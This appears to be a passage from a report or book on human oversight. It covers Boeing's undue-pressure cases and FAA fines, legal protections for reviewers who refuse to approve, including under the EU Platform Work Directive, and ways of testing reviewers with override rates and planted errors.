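Many Boeing employees still reported problems in later surveys. In 2019, 44% of the company's safety engineers reported undue pressure. When Boeing asked again, 49% said interference had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. Some of the 45% may never have felt any pressure. In an FAA survey from May to July 2021, 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence (FAA letter to Boeing, quoted in Aviación al Día, 2021). The questions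 differed too much for these surveys to show a trend, but the figures make it unlikely that the 2016 result came from one bad year or one badly worded question.

### Interference at the South Carolina plant

The FAA (2020) made more specific allegations about Boeing's 787 plant in South Carolina when it proposed two penalties totaling $1.25 million in August 2020. The larger penalty, nearly $1.07 million, was for two alleged problems. From November 2017 to July 2019, employees in two ODA units reported to managers whom the FAA had not approved to manage them. From September 2018 to May 2019, managers outside the ODA put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with their work.

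Insurance Journal reports that, according to the FAA, at least four managers were involved, including the vice president of 787 operations and the director of jet deliveries. They pressed unit members to inspect an airplane that was not ready, harassed them to work faster and threatened to replace them. The FAA also alleged that Boeing refused to interview a "highly qualified manager" in the unit for a promotion, in retaliation for reporting undue pressure. The second penalty, of $184,522, concerned quality-control failures and pressure or interference during an inspection of a single 787-9 on February 26, 2020.

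Boeing said it had itself reported the cases to the FAA, investigated them and taken corrective action. The FAA found that the unit members had done their job in both cases and made sure each airplane was safe before they issued its certificate.

That is good evidence that people with enough information and authority can withstand pressure from a vice president, but it doesn't show how often they do. A unit member who refuses has a reason to report the pressure, if only to protect herself, while one who signs has a reason to keep quiet, because a report would expose her approval. The cases that reach the FAA therefore probably make refusals look more common than they are.

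Boeing settled in February 2021 for $1,217,854. In the settlement agreement, the FAA dropped the retaliation allegation "based on further investigation of the adequacy of the evidence" and reduced the penalty by $33,333. The alleged retaliation had therefore accounted for only about 3% of the penalty before the reduction. Dropping the allegation does not establish that Boeing treated the manager fairly. Companies have many legitimate reasons not to interview a candidate, so investigators have little evidence of an illegitimate one unless somebody writes it down.

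At the same time, the FAA (2021) collected another $5.4 million from Boeing under a 2015 agreement, in which the company had paid $12 million and promised to improve its compliance with FAA rules. Boeing missed some of its targets, and some managers did not give compliance enough priority.

### What changed after the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, allows the FAA to impose larger penalties on manufacturers that put undue pressure on unit members. It also required the FAA to write rules requiring manufacturers to have a formal system for managing safety risks, with a code of ethics that puts safety first. Under the Act, the FAA had to pay more attention to how pilots respond to an airplane's systems and Congress ordered an expert review of companies that certify their own large airplanes.

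Another law in 2024 dealt with ethics training for unit members, according to the notes at CounselStack. Such training may help someone recognize undue pressure, but it would not have reached the managers in South Carolina, who were outside the ODA.

In 2019 Boeing opened an online portal where employees could report safety concerns confidentially. In June 2020 it said it had created an organization to centralize investigations of undue pressure, according to Shepardson. In 2021 it separated ODA administration from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to advise ODA unit members. It also offered these members incentive pay to attract and keep them.

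The expert panel then spent a year reviewing the results. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. They concluded that the reorganization had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. Several remained:

- Managers could still affect a unit member's salary and her place in the ranking that decides whom the company furloughs.
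- An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA.
- A manager could end up investigating a safety report from within his own chain of command.
- Some engineers had a new supervisor on paper but still reported to the old one.

Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or moved them to work they had not asked for. Employees doubted that the reporting portal was anonymous, and most preferred to tell their own manager about a problem, though that manager may be the source of the pressure.

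The furlough ranking is probably the hardest of these to police. Suppose a unit member refuses to approve a design in March and her manager ranks her near the bottom of the team in October. He can cite her slow work, and it may have been slow because she was examining the design. Even if nobody threatens her, her colleagues can conclude that refusing hurt her ranking.

The panel relied mainly on interviews, so its report can't show how common retaliation was. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether its reforms were working, which could have provided firmer evidence, but the company supplied none. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations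 (ODA)* (2024) states that the agency was tracking the completion of each one.

### The 2025 penalty

On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA found hundreds of quality violations at Boeing's factory in Renton and at a supplier's factory in Kansas. It also found another case of undue pressure. Sometime between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee outside the ODA pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already found that the airplane did not meet the standards. The FAA did not announce whether the member signed.

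In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for all the violations together, which it said was the most the law allowed (FAA, 2025). Boeing paid in full in January 2026, but the public learned of the payment only later, from Reuters (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*).

The pressure extended beyond certification. Gulf News reported that in a May 2024 Boeing survey of about 2,100 workers, fewer than half of the frontline manufacturing staff said that schedule pressure had not caused their team to lower its standards. Boeing's campaign to change its safety culture was well under way by then.

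### Whether fines of this size can deter

A rough calculation shows that these fines are small compared with the cost of delay. In 2011 Lion Air ordered 230 Boeing 737s for $22 billion, or about $96 million each. If Boeing could earn 5% a year on that money, a one-week delay in payment would cost it about $92,000 per airplane. As with the fines for understaffed hospital shifts, a company that cared only about money would compare that cost with the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined.

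If the fine for pressuring an inspector were $184,522, as it was for the 787-9 inspection, Boeing would save money on average by applying pressure unless the chance of a fine was above one in two. Even if a single act of pressure cost Boeing the whole $3.1 million, it would save money on average as long as the chance was below 3%. If inspectors had held up the 38 unfinished airplanes counted by Pierson for another week, the delay would have cost about $3.5 million.

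These figures exaggerate the cost of waiting in one way, because airlines pay deposits and negotiate discounts, but they leave out the compensation an airline may claim for a late delivery. They also leave out Boeing's strongest reason not to compromise safety, which is that crashes kill people and can ground a whole fleet, as the 2019 crash did. But a manager who wants one signature this week will probably think a crash very unlikely.

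The fine also penalizes Boeing rather than the manager who applied the pressure, who may have met his delivery target. The expert panel calculated that product safety made up about 4% of the company's annual incentive award for executives in 2022. In 2020 Boeing's board gave itself the power to take back incentive pay from executives who break safety rules or negligently supervise someone who does. This is a better deterrent than the fine, but it applies only if the conduct could materially harm Boeing, its customers or the public. If a unit member refused an executive's demand, the executive could argue that the demand had harmed nobody.

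Delay weakens the fines further. Boeing paid for the 2023–24 violations about two years after they happened. Among the Indian loan officers, a 90-day delay removed the extra effort that penalties for bad loans had produced.

The record so far is consistent with this arithmetic. Boeing paid $12 million in 2015 and promised to improve, but the FAA found interference again in 2018, 2019 and 2020. The agency fined the company in 2021 and found another case within three years. The fines did not stop managers from interfering, though they may have prevented some cases, and better reporting could explain why the FAA keeps finding more.

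Repeated violations can at least lead to harsher penalties. In the 2021 settlement, Boeing agreed that the South Carolina violations would count in its record. The FAA can use that record to justify a higher fine, or to suspend a certificate if fines have not worked.

A limit on production is a more direct threat, because managers apply pressure to deliver more airplanes. Holding a factory to five fewer airplanes a month than Boeing had planned would postpone about $480 million of sales every month at Lion Air's price. The FAA limited 737 MAX production after the door panel blew off. Ryan reports that the agency lifted the limit in October 2025 but has kept Boeing under closer oversight than before the accident.

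The FAA can also threaten to withdraw Boeing's delegated authority. In the 2021 settlement, the FAA and Boeing agreed that preventing interference is essential to Boeing's qualifications to keep that authority. But Boeing knows that the FAA delegates partly because it lacks staff. If the agency took back all the work of more than 1,000 people, it would have to find its own inspectors, and airlines would have to wait for their airplanes while it did.

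## Legal protection for people who refuse to approve

Boeing's unit members could refuse to certify an airplane, but their managers could still affect their pay and their place in the furlough ranking. Besides the power to stop an item, a reviewer therefore needs a reporting line outside production, protection from reprisal, and enough colleagues to absorb the extra work a refusal creates.

At a hypothetical ride-hailing company, software proposes suspending drivers it flags for fraud, and a reviewer approves or rejects each suspension. She notices that one driver's trips look suspicious only because of a faulty GPS signal. If she has no power to stop the suspension, she can only add a comment to the file, and the driver still loses his income. If she has the power but reports to the operations manager, whose target is to cut fraud losses this month, he can reverse her decision. Even if he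 can't reverse it, he may give her a poor annual rating, which would make her colleagues less willing to reject suspensions in similar cases.

Staffing matters because a refusal usually takes longer than an approval. Suppose five reviewers handle 120 proposed suspensions a day at 15 minutes each, which fills their combined 30 hours. Rejecting one takes another 45 minutes, because the reviewer has to phone the driver and check the trip records. Each rejection therefore leaves three more cases for her colleagues. If 12 of the 120 proposals are wrong, rejecting them all takes nine extra hours, and the team needs at least seven people. With only five, reviewers face pressure to approve from their colleagues as well as their manager.

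### Rules for nuclear plants, drugs, data and nursing

The US quality rule for nuclear plants, Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, requires quality staff to report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Nobody may inspect their own work. The plant's owner can set hold points, where work "shall not proceed without the consent" of its representative. The appendix doesn't specify how many inspectors a plant needs, and the ban on retaliation is in a separate federal rule.

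Under 21 CFR 211.22, drug manufacturers must have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging and finished drugs. The company can't release a batch until the unit has reviewed and approved its production records. However, the section doesn't specify whom the unit reports to or protect its staff from reprisal. A head of quality whose bonus depends on shipments has the legal authority to reject a batch but a financial reason to approve it. Another section requires an "adequate number of qualified personnel" to make drugs and supervise the work, but doesn't set a minimum number.

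Data protection officers, who monitor whether an organization complies with European privacy law, are legally protected but can only advise. Article 38 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to report directly to the highest level of management. Their employer must give them the resources they need, and may not instruct them how to do their tasks or dismiss or penalize them for doing the job. But if an officer objects to a new customer database, the company can still launch it.

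An employer can also give another reason for dismissing an officer. In a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, a German company said it dismissed its data protection officer because of a reorganization. The court ruled in 2022 that countries may provide stronger protection than Article 38 does, as Germany does by requiring just cause for dismissal.

Texas has a procedure called "safe harbor" for nurses who believe an assignment would violate their duty to patients. Suppose a supervisor gives a nurse nine patients when she thinks she can safely care for only five. She requests safe harbor in writing before she accepts, and then usually works the shift. A committee made up mostly of nurses, which excludes anyone who makes personnel decisions about her, has 14 days to decide whether the assignment violated her duty. If she asked in good faith, her employer may not punish her for asking,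 and the state nursing board may not discipline her for accepting the assignment.

Safe harbor protects the nurse better than it protects the patients. The nine patients still share one nurse that night, and the committee may not reach its decision until two weeks later. She can refuse outright only in narrower circumstances, such as when she lacks the basic skills the assignment requires. This limit is justified because a nurse who walked away would leave the patients with nobody. The written request also keeps her out of Elish's moral crumple zone by recording that someone else decided the staffing.

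### Article 10(2) of the Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, combines three of the four protections in one paragraph. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organize people's work through an app. About 43 million people in the EU work this way, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. Most of the directive protects those workers, but Article 10(2) also protects the people whom a platform appoints to oversee its automated systems:

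- The platform must provide "sufficient human resources" for effective oversight.
- Overseers must have the competence, training and authority they need, "including for overriding automated decisions".
- They have protection from "dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

The third point would cover a poor rating or a move to unwanted work as well as firing. But the article doesn't say whom overseers report to, so a platform can put them under the operations manager whose decisions they override.

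The word "sufficient" is as vague here as in Ohio's pharmacy rules, but the directive does give workers' representatives an opportunity to question staffing. A platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, involve the representatives, and give them the results. If the evaluation shows that overseers spend 40 seconds on each suspension, the representatives can argue that the platform has too few overseers.

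An overseer may also find her protection hard to enforce. Under Article 23, a driver who thinks the platform dismissed him for using his rights under the directive can demand written reasons. If he establishes facts that suggest retaliation, the platform must prove that it had another reason. The article gives these rights only to people who perform platform work. An overseer employed at headquarters has the right not to be dismissed for overriding the software, but the directive doesn't shift the burden of proof to the platform in her case. A court can still order the platform to disclose evidence, because that power applies to any proceedings about the directive.

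It is also unclear which reviewers count as overseers. Article 10(5) requires a human being to make any decision to suspend or terminate an account, but doesn't cover that person's training, authority or protection. Article 11 requires platforms to give workers a contact person who can explain decisions and who has competence, training and authority, but it doesn't address dismissal. A platform could assign oversight, suspension decisions and explanations to different people. Article 10(2) would then protect a colleague who studied the effects of suspensions every two years, but might not protect the reviewer who noticed the faulty GPS signal. A court could reasonably read Article 10(2) more broadly, since rejecting a proposed suspension looks a lot like overriding an automated decision.

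#### Which countries have complied

The EU directive requires member states to pass their own laws by December 2, 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report on an EUobserver survey. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had partly complied. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

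The delay matters to overseers because a directive binds governments, and an employee can't normally sue a private company under it. Until Germany passes a law, a Berlin overseer who loses her job has to rely on ordinary German employment law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. The European Commission can take late countries to court. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting a different directive, on whistleblower protection.

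The laws passed so far differ in strength. Estonia adopted the minimum the directive requires after lobbying by the platforms Bolt and Wolt, according to ERR News' *Platform Work Act passes, boosting rights for Bolt, Wolt drivers and couriers*. Wolt had objected to the draft's requirement for "continuous" human oversight, which it took to mean uninterrupted supervision, and proposed "regular" oversight instead (ERR News' *Wolt wants parts of new platform work legislation dropped*). Lithuania will not fine platforms until 2028, according to TV3's *Pavežėjams ir kurjeriams*.

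Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026) reports that Italy requires platforms to use trained staff with the authority to change or annul decisions. Key4biz's *Rider, in arrivo le tutele* (2026) adds that staff who re-examine automated decisions must have adequate autonomy. But Italy also lets software block an account for up to 72 hours for security reasons, such as preventing fraud. Article 10(5) contains no such exception, and the error the reviewer caught in the example was a false suspicion of fraud.

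Italian fines run from €3,000 to €10,000, and up to €60,000 if a violation affects at least 50 workers and concerns something as serious as pay or dismissal. A large platform could easily pay that. Dutch regulators, by contrast, fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 over automated dismissals of drivers. The directive applies the GDPR's maximum fine, the higher of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, to breaches of Article 10, but only where data protection is at stake. It is doubtful that this covers punishing an overseer.

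#### How far the directive reaches

A company counts as a digital labor platform only if its service meets four conditions. The service operates at least partly online, a customer requests it, organizing people's paid work is an essential part of it, and it uses automated systems to monitor those people or make decisions about them.

The definition covers more than taxis and food delivery. A translation agency that assigns jobs through a website and scores its translators automatically could qualify. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) calls it a common misconception that only gig-economy firms are covered. But organizing work with software is not enough for a company to qualify, as Benincasa (2026) points out about the Italian draft in *Lavoro mediante piattaforma digitale*. Article 10(2) does not protect a bank underwriter who overrides a credit score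 or a finance employee who rejects an AI agent's payment.

| Rule | Power to stop | Line outside production | Security against reprisal | Enough staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear quality, Appendix B | Yes, at hold points | Yes | In a separate rule | Not covered |
| Drug quality, 21 CFR 211.22 | Yes | Not specified | No | "Adequate", in a separate section |
| Data protection officers, Article 38 | No | Yes | Yes | Necessary resources |
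| Nurses, Texas safe harbor | Rarely | Yes, a committee of peers | Yes | Not covered |
| Platform overseers, Article 10(2) | Yes | Not specified | Yes | "Sufficient" |

None of these rules provides all four protections, and unlike the nurse staffing laws, none sets a number of reviewers. A company could fill most of the gaps by copying the nuclear reporting line and deciding how many reviewers it needs.

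### Claiming protection after a reprisal

A ban on retaliation helps a reviewer only if she can enforce it after her employer has acted. The US aviation law known as AIR21 dates from 2000, and Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers in 2020. A claim goes through these steps:

1. The employee complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, within 90 days of the reprisal.
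2. She has to show that her safety report contributed to the employer's decision. It need not have been the main reason.
3. The employer can still win by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway.
4. OSHA investigates, for which the law allows 60 days. If it finds for her, it can order the employer to take her back while the case continues.
5. Either side can ask for a hearing before a Labor Department judge within 30 days, and later appeal to the department's review board and a federal court.

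An employee who wins her case can get her job back and recover lost pay, compensation and legal costs. The standard of proof favors her, but the law protects people who report violations and doesn't list refusing to sign as a protected act. A reviewer therefore has a stronger case if she tells her employer the safety reason when she refuses.

Employers also benefit from waiting to retaliate. If a manager gives an inspector a low furlough ranking seven months after her refusal, the inspector still has 90 days from learning of the ranking to file a complaint, but the delay makes it harder to show that her refusal contributed to it.

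A contested case can take years. Karlene Petitt, a Delta Air Lines pilot, gave her managers a safety report in January 2016, and the airline sent her for a psychiatric evaluation. A Labor Department judge ruled in her favor in December 2020.

Most whistleblower complaints to OSHA fail. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that about a fifth of those closed in fiscal year 2007 ended in the worker's favor, nearly all through settlements. The figure is old and covers every whistleblower law OSHA enforced at the time. It doesn't measure how many failed complaints deserved to succeed or how many reprisals the law prevented. But a reviewer deciding whether to refuse to sign would be unwise to count on compensation.

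### Why people stay silent

Fear of being fired is only part of the reason people keep quiet. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. They mentioned fear of looking like a troublemaker or damaging a relationship more often than fear of punishment. Some thought speaking up would change nothing. The sample was small, but many of the FAA's safety staff expressed the same doubt in the agency's 2020 survey.

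A law against retaliation can't do much for reviewers who hold back because they fear unfriendly colleagues or expect their employer to ignore them. Courts won't order colleagues to be friendly. Requiring employers to answer objections in writing would do more for reviewers who expect to be ignored.

A small penalty can discourage app workers from refusing work even when nobody has forbidden them to refuse. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they had accepted rides they thought unsafe, because turning them down could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

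Many oil and construction companies give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks dangerous. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority in April 2010, but the crew carried on after abnormal results in a pressure test. The well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people. Federal investigators listed the failure to stop work among the contributing causes. In a survey a few weeks before the explosion, nearly half of the crew members questioned said that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

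The crew had convinced themselves that the test results had an innocent explanation, and people don't stop a job they believe is safe, so fear alone does not explain the disaster. Since 2013, US rules have required offshore operators to let all personnel stop work "without fear of reprisal" when they see an imminent danger. The number of stoppages at a company is a poor test of whether such a policy works, because a low number could mean either that the site is safe or that nobody dares to stop work.

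Toyota instead reduced the cost of stopping production. A worker on its assembly line who sees a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if the two of them can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. The worker doesn't have to be certain, and most pulls cost the factory very little. This works for defects that a team leader can see and fix within a minute or so, but a doubtful safety analysis can take days to resolve.

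### When the protected reviewer is wrong

Reviewers who can refuse without consequences may refuse too often. Legal protection reduces the penalty a reviewer faces for rejecting an item. If she would otherwise reject only items with more than a 20% chance of being bad, removing four-fifths of that penalty lowers her threshold to 4%. Removing all of it gives her a reason to reject anything she has the slightest doubt about, while customers and colleagues bear the delay. She could also use refusals to avoid difficult work or to retaliate against someone.

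An organization can limit this without returning the decision to production:

1. The reviewer writes down her reason when she refuses, and the item stays stopped.
2. Whoever wants the approval can appeal to a named person outside production who is competent to judge it.
3. That person decides by a fixed deadline. If he reverses the refusal, he explains why in writing and signs the approval himself.
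4. Someone later rechecks a sample of refusals as well as approvals.

A reviewer who refuses to approve needs only a few sentences to record her reason. Writing them discourages refusals she can't explain and gives her evidence if her employer later retaliates. A ten-page form would bring back the pressure to approve. When the person who overrules her signs the approval, he takes responsibility for it, and she doesn't have to sign something she rejected.

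The organization also has to decide what happens if the deadline passes without a ruling on the appeal. If the item goes ahead automatically, the person hearing appeals can reverse every refusal by doing nothing. A disputed payment can stay on hold and pass to the next level of management. Patients can't wait, so Texas lets the nurse keep working with her objection on record.

Suppose the ride-hailing reviewer rejects 40 suspensions in a month, and a recheck of 20 finds six that she should have approved. That 30% error rate is a reason to look at her training, and perhaps at how clearly the company defines fraud. Protection against reprisal shouldn't prevent her employer from dealing with repeated careless refusals, as long as it treats careless approvals the same way. The company should recheck approvals as well, because reviewers will learn to approve if only their refusals are checked.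 The sample should also be random, because an operations manager who chose the cases could target a reviewer he wanted to remove.

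## Testing review with override rates and planted errors

The ride-hailing company could recheck refusals to learn how often its reviewer wrongly rejected a suspension, but it would not learn how many bad suspensions she had approved. A manager might instead look at the override rate, which is easy to calculate: the share of proposed decisions that reviewers reject or change. If a finance team rejects 3% of the payments an AI agent proposes, its manager may take this as a sign that the team is paying attention.

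### What an override rate can prove

The override rate, *r*, combines correct and mistaken rejections:

*r* = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of items that deserve rejection. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those items that reviewers reject, and the false-rejection rate, *f*, is the share of sound items they reject. The table compares two hypothetical teams that each review 10,000 payments, of which 200 (2%) deserve rejection.

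| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |
| False-rejection rate | 1% | 2.6% |
| Bad payments rejected | 180 | 20 |
| Sound payments rejected | 98 | 255 |
| Override rate | 2.78% | 2.75% |
| Bad payments approved | 20 | 180 |

The override rates are almost identical, but the careless team approves nine times as many bad payments.

An override rate does put an upper limit on the detection rate, as in the example of the nursing-home coordinator. If 2% of payments deserve rejection and a team rejects 0.5%, it catches at most a quarter of the bad ones. If it rejects 12% instead, it must be rejecting at least a tenth of the sound ones. But both calculations need an estimate of *e*, and the organization uses reviewers because it doesn't already know which items are bad.

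### Override rates in Spain and Poland

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be harmed again. The score determines her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. Officers can raise the score if they think the risk is greater, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Ten years later, officials still put the figure at about 95% in a New York Times investigation republished as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), so either practice had hardly changed or people were repeating an old number.

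An override rate of 5% would be reasonable if about 5% of the scores were wrong and those were the ones officers changed. If 10% of the scores were too low, officers corrected at most half of them. Nobody has published the share that officers should have changed, so we can't tell whether they defer too much from the fact that they left 95% of scores unchanged. According to an account of an audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raised scores less often when they felt overworked. Production pressure would have this effect, but the audit's sample was not representative.

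Poland's rules discouraged overrides. From 2014, job centers there used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG's *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* reports that it was difficult to change a person's profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that people had no right of appeal. Clerks who disagreed with many profiles might still have changed very few, so a low override rate would be poor evidence that the software was accurate.

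At Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, workers overrode 34% of the labels calling for an investigation. Because a technical fault had shown workers known errors, researchers could also calculate something close to a detection rate, which was 43%.

### How to plant an error

An organization can create known errors deliberately, by planting them among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. The UK's data protection regulator recommends a version of this test called "mystery shopping". The errors are called seeded errors. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, ran such a test in the breast screening service of an American hospital, and their method would suit many other checkpoints:

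1. **Choose realistic errors.** They selected 50 mammograms that showed cancer, with different types of tumor and levels of difficulty. They added 50 from women who had shown no sign of cancer for at least two more years.
2. **Insert them blind.** They gave the images fictitious names and records and added them to the ordinary work over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing a planted case.
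3. **Stop them from taking effect.** A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned at that point that the case was a test. The researchers also kept the planted cases out of the official results.
4. **Score the decisions.** The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, so their detection rate was 70%. They also flagged 20% of the healthy cases.
5. **Give feedback.** In routine use, the organization would show reviewers what they had missed and look for errors that several of them had missed.

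For the finance team, the third step is the most dangerous to get wrong. If the company plants an invoice with a changed bank account and a reviewer approves it, the payment system has to cancel the payment before any money moves. The system must also give the reviewer no sign beforehand that the invoice is a test.

The healthy mammograms are as important as the cancers, because they reveal false rejections. An organization that plants sound items gets an estimate of *f*, which it can use to work out how many real items deserve rejection:

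*e* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*d* − *f*)

For the careful team, this gives (2.78% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 2%. When bad items are rare, a small error in the false-rejection rate can change the result a lot. If the test had measured that rate as 2% instead of 1%, the same formula would give 0.9%, less than half the true share. The formula also assumes that planted errors are exactly as hard to catch as real ones.

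### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the finance team catches 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%. Luck affects that result, so the team's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89% (the 95% confidence interval). If the team catches 45 of 50 in the next test, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

Proving that reviewers miss very little takes more tests. If a team missed 5% of errors, its chance of catching *n* in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This first drops below 5% when *n* is 59, so a team must catch 59 planted errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%. If it misses one, it needs 93 tests in total. Even a team that misses only 1% of errors has just a 55% chance of catching 59 in a row, so missing one of the 59 doesn't show that the team is bad.

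These numbers make it much easier to test a team than a person. Suppose each of the 17 payment reviewers gets one planted error a week. The company adds 17 requests to about 6,000 real ones and has 51 results after three weeks. It would need almost a year to collect 50 results for any one reviewer.

### Why people miss rare errors

A test full of errors overstates how well reviewers perform in daily work, though it gives results faster. Nine months after the trial with planted cases ended, Evans and colleagues asked six of the radiologists to read all 100 images in about three hours. Half of the images showed cancer, compared with about 1% in daily work. The radiologists missed 12% of the cancers, down from 30% in daily work. Seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed were found by all six radiologists.

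This is an example of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. The classic demonstration is *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which volunteers looked for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. Their miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained airport screeners miss rare targets too. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

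These misses might occur because people become worse at telling targets from harmless items, or because they demand stronger evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence but did not become reliably worse at telling targets from harmless items. Shifts were larger in smaller studies, which suggests that journals may have favored striking results and that the average is somewhat too high.

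Demanding stronger evidence can be sensible when bad items are rare. Suppose a reviewer notices an oddity that is ten times as common in fraudulent payments as in sound ones. The payment has a 91% chance of being fraudulent if half of all payments are, but only a 9% chance if 1% are. If she rejects items with more than a 20% chance of being bad, she would reject the payment in the first case and approve it in the second. She would be using the evidence correctly, but when fraud is rare she would approve most of the frauds whose only signs are small oddities.

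Inattention probably adds to the problem. People may stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and a study of 60 people linked missed rare targets to mind wandering (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Most of these experiments involve searching an image, which is a different task from reading an invoice or approving an AI agent's commands. Researchers tested the latter in 2026. Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people counted more borderline items as belonging to it. An organization therefore can't assume how rarity affects its own reviewers, and should test them with about as many errors as they meet in ordinary work.

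### Threat images in airport security

Airports routinely test screeners with planted errors. In threat-image projection (TIP), software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports the threat, the system tells her it was a test and records the result. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they resume work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*.

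TIP also makes threats seem more common, which might counteract the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection improved at airports that adopted TIP, compared with those that did not. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging. But the adopting airports could have differed in other ways, and TIP performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is.

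Becker and colleagues tested planted targets on students who searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. In one experiment, the researchers planted extra targets, four-fifths of which were the same kind. Students found 70.5% of the real targets of that kind without the planted ones and 78.9% with them. The rise for the other kind was 3 percentage points and could have been due to chance. In another experiment, students did not get better at finding a target that the researchers never planted.

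Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double screening, in which two people read every image and a third settles disagreements. The Australian state of Victoria screens mammograms this way. With planted targets, only one person read each image, and the time saved went to the planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers, who were not radiologists, found more real targets but probably also raised more false alarms. They did not become clearly better at telling targets from harmless shapes, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

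Planting errors therefore seems to make people more willing to report a problem, at least for the kinds of problem they have seen planted. That may help in baggage screening, where missing a bomb is far worse than taking a second look at a bag. It could do harm where false rejections have serious consequences, such as at a checkpoint for insulin prescriptions.

Feedback also teaches reviewers how common errors are. Caruso and colleagues found that people demanded even stronger evidence before reporting a rare target when they got feedback after every item, probably because most of the feedback confirmed there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted targets and recommend doing so, especially when someone misses one.

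### What goes wrong with planted errors

Reviewers may recognize planted errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 TIP images. About a third looked wrong in some way. For instance, a gun seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse, an implausible place to hide it. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag.

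Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the planted threats. Some may have learned to look for bad image editing, which would raise their scores without making passengers safer. A finance company would have the same problem if every planted invoice came from a supplier that nobody had heard of. To check for this, it could ask a few reviewers afterwards to pick out the planted invoices from a batch that also contains real ones. If they do much better than chance, the planted invoices need to look more realistic.

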